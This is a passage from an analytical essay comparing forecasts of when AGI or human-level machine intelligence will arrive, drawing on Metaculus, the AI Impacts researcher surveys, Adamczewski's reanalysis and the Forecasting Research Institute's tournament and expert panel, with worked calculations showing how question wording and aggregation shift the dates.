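Metaculus forecasts may also be biased against dramatic outcomes. A commenter quoted in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* half-jokingly recommends giving human extinction the lowest possible probability, because nobody will be around to care about the points if it happens. The same incentive could apply more weakly to AGI, if forecasters who expect it to transform the world don't expect to care about their Metaculus scores afterwards.

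The best reply is that a small reward doesn't encourage forecasters to enter a wrong answer. Metaculus uses a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get the highest expected score by entering the probability they believe. On a yes-or-no question, someone who believes the chance is 80% can expect 28 points for entering 80% and 21 for entering 90%. Entering 80% would still have the higher expected score if every score were divided by fifty.

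Even small rewards can encourage people to copy the crowd's forecast, which is the easiest way to get a decent score on Metaculus. The site hides that forecast only for a while after a question opens. Each copy counts as a new forecast and gets a high weight, although it adds no information. If many people do this, the median will respond too slowly to news, and the number of forecasters will make the date look better supported than it is.

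## The surveys of published AI researchers

AI Impacts, which Katja Grace leads, has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It writes to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences, so respondents don't seek out the question themselves. They also can't copy a crowd forecast, because they answer privately and only once.

The 2023 survey is the largest of the four and the one people usually quote. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 at five conferences and in one journal. They found email addresses for 20,066 people, but about 1,600 addresses failed. Of the remaining 18,459 researchers, 2,778 (15%) answered. The team offered each respondent $50 because a trial on a small part of the list had shown that payment substantially raised the response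 rate.

### From three answers to one date

For each milestone, a respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half the respondents said how many years it would take until the chance of HLMI reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years.

AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's three points to get a probability for every year, then averaged everyone's probabilities year by year. The published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. People usually call it the median, but it is not the median of the respondents' individual dates.

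| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and by thirteen years in the next fourteen months. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys. AI Impacts also invited authors from four more venues in 2023, but this doesn't explain the change, since respondents from the two original conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample.

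Respondents changed their minds much less about specific abilities. Both surveys asked about the same 32 tasks, and the expected dates for these moved only one year earlier on average. For 11 of the tasks, the date moved later. Distant dates have more room to move, but the change for the tasks was also smaller as a share of the wait. Thirteen years is about a third of the wait until 2060, while one year is perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the wait for most of the tasks. The respondents seem to have revised their general impression of AI more than their expectations of what it would soon be able to do.

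### The gap between tasks and occupations

HLMI requires unaided machines to be able to do "every task" "better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor requires the same for "all occupations". Both definitions exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Both include the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

Since jobs consist of tasks, full automation should come no later than HLMI, or soon after it if combining tasks into a job takes extra skill. The 69-year gap in the 2023 survey is consistent with earlier results, as the gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

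AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap doesn't come from asking different kinds of people. Nor does the averaging create it. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the raw answers:

| | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait for a 10% chance | 5 years | 40 years |
| Median wait for a 50% chance | 20 years | 70 years |
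| Median wait for a 90% chance | 50 years | 100 years |
| Median chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Median chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

The expected waits for full automation have shortened since the first survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the median answers from the 2016 survey as 50, 100 and 200 years. By 2023 the middle figure had fallen to 70 years and the last to 100. Even so, respondents expected to wait longer for a 50% chance of full automation than for a 90% chance of HLMI.

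Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. One is that only the HLMI question asked people to assume that science continues without major disruption, so respondents to the other question may have allowed for wars or economic collapse. This could explain at most a small part of the gap, because disasters would have to prevent 14 of every 15 arrivals to reduce a 30% chance within 20 years to 2%.

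The order of the questions is a more plausible cause. Before dating full automation, respondents dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs. The most common answers were computer and mathematical occupations (91 responses), the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). Many respondents apparently thought that work like their own would take longest to automate, although AI has since advanced fastest in software.

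Respondents may also have read the two definitions differently than AI Impacts intended. They may have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", and some may have estimated when AI would be adopted, despite the instruction not to. If physical work explains the gap, 2047 is closer to a forecast for office work and research, and 2116 is closer to a forecast that includes robots.

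The researchers' other answers make it harder to take both dates literally. The median respondent gave an 80% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within 30 years of HLMI. If HLMI arrives in 2047, that window closes in 2077, 39 years before the forecast date for full automation, 2116. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Mowshowitz wondered whether respondents really expected AI that does everything better than people to exist for several generations while the world stayed more or less normal. He suspected they had not thought very hard about it.

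Most people who quote the survey don't mention the later date, which is for full automation. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the survey and found seven that reported either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Nothing in the survey shows that the HLMI date, 2047, is the better forecast.

### A year or a probability

The answers also depend on whether AI Impacts asks for a year or for a probability. Respondents who named years for given probabilities gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, while those who gave probabilities for given years put that date at 2057. The published estimate of 2047 gives both groups equal weight.

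The same doubling appears in the raw answers. The first group's median wait was 5 years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance. The second group's median chance reached 10% at 10 years and 50% at 40 years. The 20-year gap at 50% is larger than the ten to fifteen years that Sarma and colleagues attribute to framing in general.

The wording of the question also affects forecasts for much simpler milestones. When AI Impacts asked for the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50%. But when it asked other respondents for the year when that chance would reach 50%, about 85% named a year before 2043.

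The years in the question may act as a hint. Someone who reads "within 40 years" may take several decades to be a reasonable wait, while someone who sees only percentages has to come up with a number of years unprompted. But this is a guess, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know which version is more accurate. Weighting the two versions equally is a compromise, and there is no evidence for or against it.

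Adamczewski mentions that a purist could object to calling these differences disagreement among experts, because the experts may have no settled opinion if a small change of wording would change the dates they give.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis

AI Impacts also had to make choices when analyzing the answers. Adamczewski wrote new code for the 2023 data and changed several of those choices to see how much they affected the results.

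The original analysis fitted a gamma distribution, a right-skewed curve with two adjustable values, to each person's three answers. With only two values to adjust, the curve can't always match all three. One respondent thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski used more flexible curves that match all three answers exactly. The individual fits improved, in some cases greatly, but the combined forecast hardly changed.

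The next choice is how to combine the curves. Averaging the years doesn't work, because some respondents answered "never" and AI Impacts entered this as 100 million years. The mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation was 784,000 years, and about one "never" in 130 answers is enough to produce that figure. AI Impacts therefore averaged the probabilities instead, and Adamczewski took the median probability.

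Suppose, with invented numbers, that five researchers give these chances of arrival:

| By | Five answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 0%, 0%, 5%, 60%, 95% | 32% | 5% |
| 2090 | 10%, 60%, 95%, 100%, 100% | 73% | 95% |

Two confident people raise the mean well above the median for 2040, and one doubter keeps it well below the median for 2090. Using the median instead of the mean therefore lowers the early probabilities and raises the late ones, so the combined forecast looks more certain. The date at which it reaches 50% need not change much, and it barely did for either of the survey's two milestones.

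Adamczewski's largest change was to treat the two milestones as one question in different words and pool the answers, with equal weight for each.

| Version | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, with medians and flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

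(The original method gives 2110 for full automation in Adamczewski's table and 2116 in the published paper.)

The pooled date is 26 years later than the usual headline date and 37 years earlier than the date for full automation. Almost all of these differences come from pooling, because the other two changes have little effect on the 50% date. But pooling with the original averages would have put the 80% date somewhere between 2110 and 2843, so its move to 2103 must come from using medians.

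The way the survey asked its questions affects the forecast date far more than the statistical analysis does. Asking about occupations instead of tasks adds more than 60 years to the date, and asking for probabilities instead of years adds 17 years, while the shape of the curve adds almost nothing.

Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement, and very low confidence that medians are better than means. The 2073 date depends especially on giving the two questions equal weight. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question, so Adamczewski had to count answers about occupations more than once. Without that step, the date would have been closer to 2047. If the two questions mean different things to respondents, 2073 is not a forecast of either.

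The spread of opinion is a more reliable result. In the pooled data, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. Earlier charts showed a narrow band around the average, which readers could easily mistake for the range of opinion, but it only indicated how precisely AI Impacts had estimated the average. Many researchers may be unaware of how much they disagree, since 44% thought their own HLMI date differed "not much" from the typical researcher's and only 10% thought it differed a lot.

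Adamczewski advises against quoting any single year and suggests saying instead that the researchers think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 and likely (80%) by 2103.

### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that the expected dates moved earlier again. The sample was 43% smaller than in 2023.

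The answers were 21 months old when the survey was published and are now two years old. The respondents had not seen Anthropic's Claude Code or any of the models that led Kokotajlo, Lifland and the Metaculus crowd in 2026 to forecast earlier dates. For example, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives their median date for a mathematical feat such as solving a Millennium Prize problem as about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in the month the survey came out.

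A delay this long matters more because researchers' views can change quickly. The HLMI date had already moved by thirteen years in little more than a year, so a survey taken today could easily give a very different result. Newspapers that report the findings as what AI researchers think in 2026 are describing opinions from before most of the recent progress.

### Those who did not answer

In 2023, 85% of the invited researchers didn't respond. If they expect different things from AI than the respondents do, a larger sample won't correct the result.

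The response rate is ordinary. In one analysis of 199 surveys, the median was 26%, but surveys sent to more than 20,000 people usually get about 10%. A more recent survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues, got 4%.

AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the method gives several reasons to expect little bias. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most recipients could not know what the questions would be. About 15% of people who saw the questions left without answering any, and 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end.

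Some researchers did decline to take part because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll in which such objections accounted for about 10% of non-responses, and she thinks the true share is probably lower.

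Even if 10% of the non-respondents (8.5% of everyone AI Impacts contacted) gave HLMI no chance by 2047, and the rest thought like the respondents, the average probability for 2047 would fall only from 50% to about 46%. That would delay the headline date by several years, but not by decades.

Other differences push the date the other way. People who did their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, and they were only 84% as likely as the average researcher to respond. If they made up half of the people AI Impacts contacted, equal participation would bring the date forward by about:

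0.5 × (1 − 0.84) × 11 ≈ 0.9 years

Women were about a third less likely than average to take part. They tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but made up only about a tenth of the researchers on the list.

Many suspect that people worried about AI were more likely to respond. The best evidence against this in the FAQ is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of superhuman machines also gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. This is good evidence about the risk figures but weaker evidence about the dates, since a person with average views on risk can still have unusual views on timing.

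None of these checks deals with who was on the list. Sarma and colleagues point out that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Someone who thought AI was a dead end would be less likely to publish papers on it. Company leaders have the same bias, and probably a stronger one.

### Researchers as forecasters

Grace and colleagues don't claim that their respondents are skilled forecasters. Earlier research has found that specialists often predict events in their own subject poorly, and when HLMI arrives depends partly on investment, chip supply and regulation, which most machine-learning researchers don't study. Half of the respondents had also worked in their area of AI for five years or less, which is less experience than the word "expert" suggests.

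The surveyed researchers know the technology and have watched it improve closely. That should help most with questions about particular tasks in the next few years. They have much less relevant knowledge when a question covers every occupation in the economy.

A large group's average can be accurate even when the individual guesses are poor, which is the usual argument for surveying thousands of researchers. Averaging reduces errors that differ from person to person, because guesses that are too early offset guesses that are too late, but it doesn't reduce errors that everyone shares. The 17-year effect of asking for a probability instead of a year remained after AI Impacts had combined hundreds of answers of each kind, and it would probably remain with ten times as many. A large sample gives a precise result for each wording, but it can't show which wording to trust.

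Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates. She argues that governments have to guess about AI's future anyway, and that many informed guesses are often better than the decision-maker's own unstated guess. Her argument is a good reason to ask researchers, but it doesn't justify planning around 2047.

Changes between surveys are more informative than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts keeps its questions almost identical and any bias from the wording should affect every survey similarly. Researchers expected HLMI sooner in 2023 than in 2022, whichever way AI Impacts asked. Even the half of respondents who gave later dates in 2023 put it 34 years away, while the combined forecast of 2022 implied 37 years.

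## The superforecaster tournament and the expert panel

In 2023, AI Impacts paid its respondents the same amount regardless of how good their answers were. The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 that rewarded accuracy and good arguments, and since 2025 it has put new questions to a standing panel of experts every month. Superforecasters took part in both, so readers can compare the dates they forecast with the specialists' dates.

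### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that it had 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. The superforecasters' earlier successes were mostly on short-term questions about politics and economics. Only some of the experts worked on AI, while others studied nuclear war, biological threats or catastrophic risk in general.

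Participants in the tournament refined their forecasts over four stages by working in teams with other forecasters. Each team wrote up its main arguments, and the institute gave prizes for good ones. The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for distant questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer. If everyone expects the others to be careful and well informed, the best way to predict their answer is to look for the true one.

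Two questions dealt with human-level AI. One asked for the chance that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about superintelligence, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. The other asked when a single "advanced AI" system would meet four requirements that also appear in the two Metaculus questions: the two-hour Turing test, the knowledge test, the programming test and *Montezuma's Revenge*. It did not include the model car requirement.

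| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Advanced AI, median year | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Advanced AI, 90% interval | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |

Few of the 169 participants answered these questions. The Bostrom row uses answers from about 30 superforecasters and at most 15 experts, only five of whom specialized in AI.

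Discussion brought the superforecasters closer together. The spread of their dates for advanced AI shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the AI experts' spread grew by 35%. On the Bostrom question, the AI experts' spread tripled, but there were only five of them, so one person could have caused that.

Teams that leaned towards early dates pointed to recent progress and to scaling, the tendency of larger models trained on more data to keep improving. One team saw "no clear signs of it slowing down anytime soon". These teams also noted that people who had thought about the subject longest tended to expect AGI sooner. Others replied that this reasoning gave too much weight to the last few years, and that AGI would need new breakthroughs if scaling stopped working. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

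### Three dates from the same group

The superforecasters' best-known date, 2060, is their median answer to the advanced AI question. An AI could meet that question's four requirements, like the Metaculus criteria, without being able to do most people's jobs, so 2060 is not quite a date for AGI. Even so, it was 20 years later than the Metaculus median at the time for the stronger question, which has harder requirements.

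The institute also ran Cotra's biological anchors model using the superforecasters' answers for several of the inputs, while keeping Cotra's own estimate of how much computation training would take. This gave a median of about 2080 for transformative AI, so the 2060 figure did not come from that model.

The Bostrom question points to a similar year. The superforecasters' probability rises from 20.5% in 2050 to 74.8% in 2100, and a straight line between those points crosses 50% in:

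2050 + 50 × (50 − 20.5) / (74.8 − 20.5) ≈ 2077

A survey after the tournament produced even later forecasts. The 78 superforecasters who replied gave a median 13% chance of AGI by 2070, where AGI meant cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, or a change just as profound. The straight line above gives about 42% for the Bostrom question by that year.

Some of the answers contradict each other. The superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance by 2100. About 26% of them gave AGI at least even odds by 2070, yet 38% agreed it would arrive within 50 years. The survey offered no rewards and involved no teamwork, so people may have answered quickly.

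These inconsistencies make any single AGI date from the tournament unreliable. In every answer, though, the superforecasters thought AGI very unlikely by 2030 and less likely than not by 2050. Their record in forecasting politics gives limited support to such a distant forecast about technology. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 shorter-range questions from the tournament.

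### The expert panel

The institute's newer project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who make forecasts every month, though not all of them answer every time. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, as well as 58 superforecasters and about a thousand members of the public.

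Experts on the panel disagree a great deal, but mostly with others in their own profession. There is little sign that economists make the panel's dates late or that industry staff make them early. In the first three waves, 32 of 408 comparisons between the professions showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

The AGI forecast comes from Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. To count as AGI, a system must be on sale and outperform a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so for at most five times the cost of human labor.

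A footnote to the published results gives a different definition, under which AI must exceed top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard of skill, so someone who had it in mind could reasonably give a later date.

The panel decides by majority vote whether a system qualifies. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will decide one does before 2100 and, if so, a date of 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance, with a slightly earlier date of 2047.

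### From 2050 to 2057

The experts' median of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees on AGI this century. With that chance included, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches:

0.50 / 0.80 = 62.5%

This is halfway between the 50% that the experts give for 2050 and the 75% they give for 2065. Linear interpolation therefore puts the overall median at:

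2050 + 15 × (62.5 − 50) / (75 − 50) = 2057.5

The overall median is thus about 2057. By the same method, the overall chance reaches 25% around 2042. It reaches 75% when the conditional probability is almost 94%, which happens between 2065 and 2100. Linear interpolation would put that date near 2091, but the published figures don't show the shape of the curve in those years.

The adjustment depends heavily on the 80% chance the experts gave to AGI before 2100. If they had given 90%, the overall median would be 2053. At 60% it would be about 2077, and below 50% it would not fall in this century.

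All of this treats the group's median answers as if they came from one person. Two invented panels, each with three experts, show how large an error that can cause. Within each row, the experts' answers appear in the same order in every column.

| Panel | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Year, if it happens | Each expert's overall median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95%, 80%, 30% | 2035, 2050, 2080 | About 2036, about 2057, none |
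| B | 95%, 80%, 30% | 2080, 2035, 2050 | About 2081, about 2040, none |

Both panels have a median probability of 80% and a median year of 2050, but the middle expert's overall date is 2057 in panel A and 2081 in panel B. The real panel is probably more like A, because people who doubt that AGI will arrive this century are likely to expect it late if it does. So 2057 is a reasonable estimate, but confirming it would require the individual answers.

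The institute's summary gives no quartiles for superforecasters. If their conditional forecast is as spread out as the experts', their overall median is about 2054, and they give AGI roughly a 44% chance by 2050, about double the 20.5% from the tournament. The experts give it a 40% chance by 2050, slightly lower than the 2022 experts' 45.5%. These comparisons are loose because the people and the definitions differ, but the large gap between the two groups in 2022 is gone.

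### Between an eight-hour task and AGI

In the same wave, panelists forecast when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, with 80% success on METR's measure. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Experts therefore expect about 20 years between that milestone and AGI, and superforecasters expect 19, even assuming AGI arrives this century.

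In between, AI systems must, among other things, become able to complete longer tasks. Going from eight-hour tasks to ones that take a working year of 2,000 hours requires eight doublings. That would take less than five years at the seven-month doubling time METR originally found, and a little more than two years at the more recent pace of three and a half months.

However, the experts seem to have expected much slower growth. The best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which means one doubling about every seven months. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.2 more doublings, but a date of 2030 allows three to four years for them, or one doubling roughly every two and a half to three years. If growth stayed that slow, the eight doublings to a working year would take another 19 to 26 years, enough to explain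 the whole wait until 2050.

Panelists may not have reasoned this way, but anyone who shares the experts' AGI date and expects time horizons to keep growing quickly has to explain the 20 years some other way. METR estimated the time horizon of a preview of Claude Mythos at just over three hours while the survey was still open, so panelists who answered early had seen less progress than those who answered at the end.

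The superforecasters' answers imply that the length of tasks AI can complete will double every 10 to 20 months after 2026. At that rate, AI would reach year-long tasks between about 2035 and 2041, which leaves roughly six to twelve years for everything else the definition requires.

Much of that comes from the word "every". The system has to outperform strong professionals in all primarily non-physical occupations, so the date depends on the last occupation in which it does so, much as the Metaculus date depends on the last requirement to be met. An AI that succeeds at 80% of METR's tidy software tasks may still fall short of a good lawyer or manager, whose work a computer can't easily check. The cost limit is less likely to cause a delay, if other work is like METR's tasks, for which Redwood Research puts the cost of AI at about 3% of the human cost.

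The system also has to be on sale, so AI that a company keeps for its own use does not count, however capable it is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (May and June 2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some panelists wrote that Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model showed that AI had already reached a dangerous level. Others thought that such voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary. Government restrictions or voluntary restraint could delay the panel's AGI date even if the technology is developed on schedule.

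Panelists' written reasons in other waves show that similar forecasts can rest on different views. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a survey from late 2025, some attributed the high value of AI companies and the rush to build data centers to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to let companies raise their revenue dramatically without hiring. A fall in investment is an obvious reason for someone in the first group to expect a long wait after 2030, but someone in the second group needs a different reason, such as the difficulty of automating the last few occupations.

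### Predicting a vote

Someone has to judge how a question about AGI in 2050 turned out. The tournament relied on Bostrom's judgment, and the panel relies on a majority vote of its own members. Votes are easy to count, so the institute can score the forecasts even if people still disagree about what AI can do. However, those forecasts predict the panel's vote rather than AI's actual capabilities.

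A question in the panel's first wave led to a dispute. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, then estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompetes any human software engineer. The experts' average answer for that scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

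Yarrow Bouchard, a reader, spotted the mistake, and titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through its consequences. Suppose that an expert believes rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert also thinks the panel would vote "rapid" with 90% probability if progress really were rapid, and with 20% probability if it were not. The chance of a "rapid" vote is then:

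0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36

An accurate forecast of the vote would therefore be 36%, even though the expert's own belief is 23%.

The actual question was less direct, because it asked for a share of the panel rather than a probability. Suppose the same expert thinks that 85% of panelists would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and 20% if it were not. The average of these shares, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is about 35%. That is the best answer under the institute's scoring rule, which penalizes the squared error. If the rule penalized the absolute error instead, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely outcome.

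Few panelists probably did this in the middle of a long survey. The question was three and a half pages long, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. titotal concluded that nobody can tell which question respondents were answering.

The institute corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, its research director, defended the general approach, arguing that a panelist who might call progress rapid whatever happens can still make a useful prediction about what everyone else will say. He added that the report's main findings did not depend on this one question. titotal accepted that, but still wanted the institute to ask panelists directly what they believe and to add separate questions that it can score. That seems the better design, since it requires only one extra question and readers usually want to know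 about AI rather than the panel.

The AGI question asks for the probability that a majority of the panel will say AGI exists, so forecasters are less likely to confuse that probability with the share of panelists who will say so. The first of titotal's two calculations still applies. Someone who is 90% sure that AGI will exist before 2100, and 90% sure that the panel would recognize it, should answer about 81%. About half of the remaining doubt is about the panel. Panelists could also make the opposite error and declare AGI too early, as Huang and Brockman arguably did in September.

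A vote can also come years after the event if skeptics take time to persuade. The institute plans to run the panel until 2028, so for most of the dates in question, panelists have to imagine how a future panel would vote.

### Since the first wave

Wave 8 was the first to include a question about when AGI will arrive, and it also repeated an older one about AI's overall importance in 2040. Panelists answered the older question on a ten-level scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

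In Wave 8, experts gave on average a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040. Their answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance of it by 2039. Many of them apparently think AI could matter as much as agriculture without meeting the panel's definition of AGI.

Waves 9 and 10, run between May and July 2026, brought no new AGI date, but wave 10 asked about economic growth in a world where, by 2030, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects advanced economies in that world to grow by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% in recent decades, and gives a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. The superforecasters of 2022 also did not equate AGI with explosive growth, giving AGI a 13% chance by 2070 and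 explosive growth less than 4%.

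## How much of the gap remains when the question is the same

The AI Futures Project's date of 2027 and the expert panel's 2050 are 23 years apart, but they are answers to different questions. The panel also answered six months earlier, and only the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody slows AI down. Adjusting both dates for these differences gives a rough idea of how much the forecasters really disagree.

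### From 2027 to 2050

Lifland and colleagues' 2027 forecast is for a Superhuman AI Researcher, while the panel's AGI has to outperform strong professionals in every kind of office work. Their nearest equivalent to the panel's AGI is TED-AI, which has to match top experts, a higher standard than the panel's 90th percentile, but only at "virtually all" cognitive tasks. They give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, so their medians fall around the end of 2027 or somewhat later. Switching to TED-AI therefore adds perhaps a year to their forecast.

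Other forecasters would expect the same step to take much longer. Tadepalli finds it plausible that work without clear right answers will slow AI down even after it has automated AI research. Someone who is sure of this could accept 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher and still expect AGI in 2045. The effect of changing the milestone therefore depends on what a forecaster believes about AI, not just on definitions.

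The no-slowdown condition is harder to measure, because the AI Futures Project chose not to estimate how likely various slowdowns are. Kokotajlo's August forecast allows a rough estimate, though. He gave the Automated Coder a 50% chance of arriving by November 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Suppose there is a 25% chance that governments or companies delay it beyond 2030. The overall median is then the date at which his own curve reaches:

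0.50 / 0.75 ≈ 67%

A straight line between his two dates reaches 67% in November 2028, a year after his published median. If the chance of such a delay were above 50%, the median would fall after 2030, no matter how fast the technology could have advanced.

The panel's definition also requires the system to be on sale and most panelists to agree that it qualifies. Either requirement could add months or years, and there is no good basis for estimating how much.

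The choice of statistic for the panel widens the gap. The panel's median is about 2057 when it includes the chance that the panel never agrees on AGI this century. The wording of the question can't explain why the panel's date is so late, because the panelists named years, and in the AI Impacts survey people who named years gave earlier dates than those who didn't.

The last adjustment is for the six months between the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute hasn't published a newer AGI date, so this adjustment relies on other forecasters. Between spring and December, the Metaculus median for the stronger question moved earlier by nearly three years. If the panel's overall median also moved earlier by three years, it would now be about 2054.

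However, forecasts of distant dates can shift by more years. The remaining wait on Metaculus halved, from about seven years to three and a half. Halving the panel's 31-year wait would give about 2042. The smaller change seems more likely, because the panel's members had revised their views of AI's importance only slightly in the nine months before the survey.

| Adjustment | AI Futures Project | Expert panel | How firm the estimate is |
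|---|---|---|---|
| Published date | 2027 | 2050 | – |
| Similar milestone | About 2028 | – | Inferred from the authors' chances for TED-AI |
| Slowdowns allowed | About 2029 | – | Assumes a 25% chance of a long delay |
| On sale and recognized by a majority | Later | – | No estimate |
| Chance of "not before 2100" included | – | About 2057 | Fairly firm |
| Updated to late 2026 | – | 2042 to 2054 | Borrowed from Metaculus |

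This leaves a gap of 13 to 25 years, minus any years the sale and the vote would add to the earlier date. The original gap was 23 years, so the adjustments may have removed less than half of it, and possibly none.

The panel's two main groups also gave similar answers to the same question, with the superforecasters' median only three years earlier than the experts'. Most of the remaining gap must therefore come from differences between individuals.

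### Forecasters who agree on the question

FutureSearch chooses forecasts that already have similar definitions. Its tracker covers 15 forecasters, most of them individuals, and uses the definition "Most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans". In April 2026, their medians ranged from the late 2020s to the mid-2040s. FutureSearch says the shared definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them, so the gap on a single question could be somewhat smaller. Everyone who updated between January and April moved to an earlier date, which suggests that they interpreted the latest news similarly, though they still disagreed by well over a decade.

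Five members of Sentinel, a forecasting team, all estimated when an AI system will be "much better than the best human at every cognitive task", assuming no deliberate slowdown and no catastrophe. Their medians were 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. Three were within a year of each other, but the full range was 20 years. One forecaster saw a 10% chance of such a system by October 2027, while at least one other answered "never" for the date by which the chance would reach 90%.

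A reader objected that "much better" was too vague, and that their own median could be anything from a few years to a few centuries away depending on how Sentinel defined the phrase. The team replied that a more exact definition wasn't worth the trouble in a regular bulletin. So some of the 20 years may come from different readings of the same words.

Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same equations and the same precise milestones, but in August their medians for the Automated Coder were still about two years apart. The AI Futures Project had earlier attributed the difference mostly to intuition. Kokotajlo felt that progress in coding agents was heading for an Automated Coder in 2027 or 2028, and Lifland felt that it would take longer. They also disagree about how fast AI's research judgment improves. In August, Kokotajlo set that input at 3 and Lifland set it at 2.3.

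Sarma and colleagues write that people in AI companies and research groups also often reach very different conclusions, despite having similar training and the same data. They trace the disagreement to different views on how far current methods can go, how fast progress will be once AI helps with research, and how quickly the economy will change as a result.

### Whether automated research speeds up progress

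The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes three plausible paths up to 2030. Progress could slow down, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically because AI speeds up AI research. Forecasts of early dates mostly depend on the third path.

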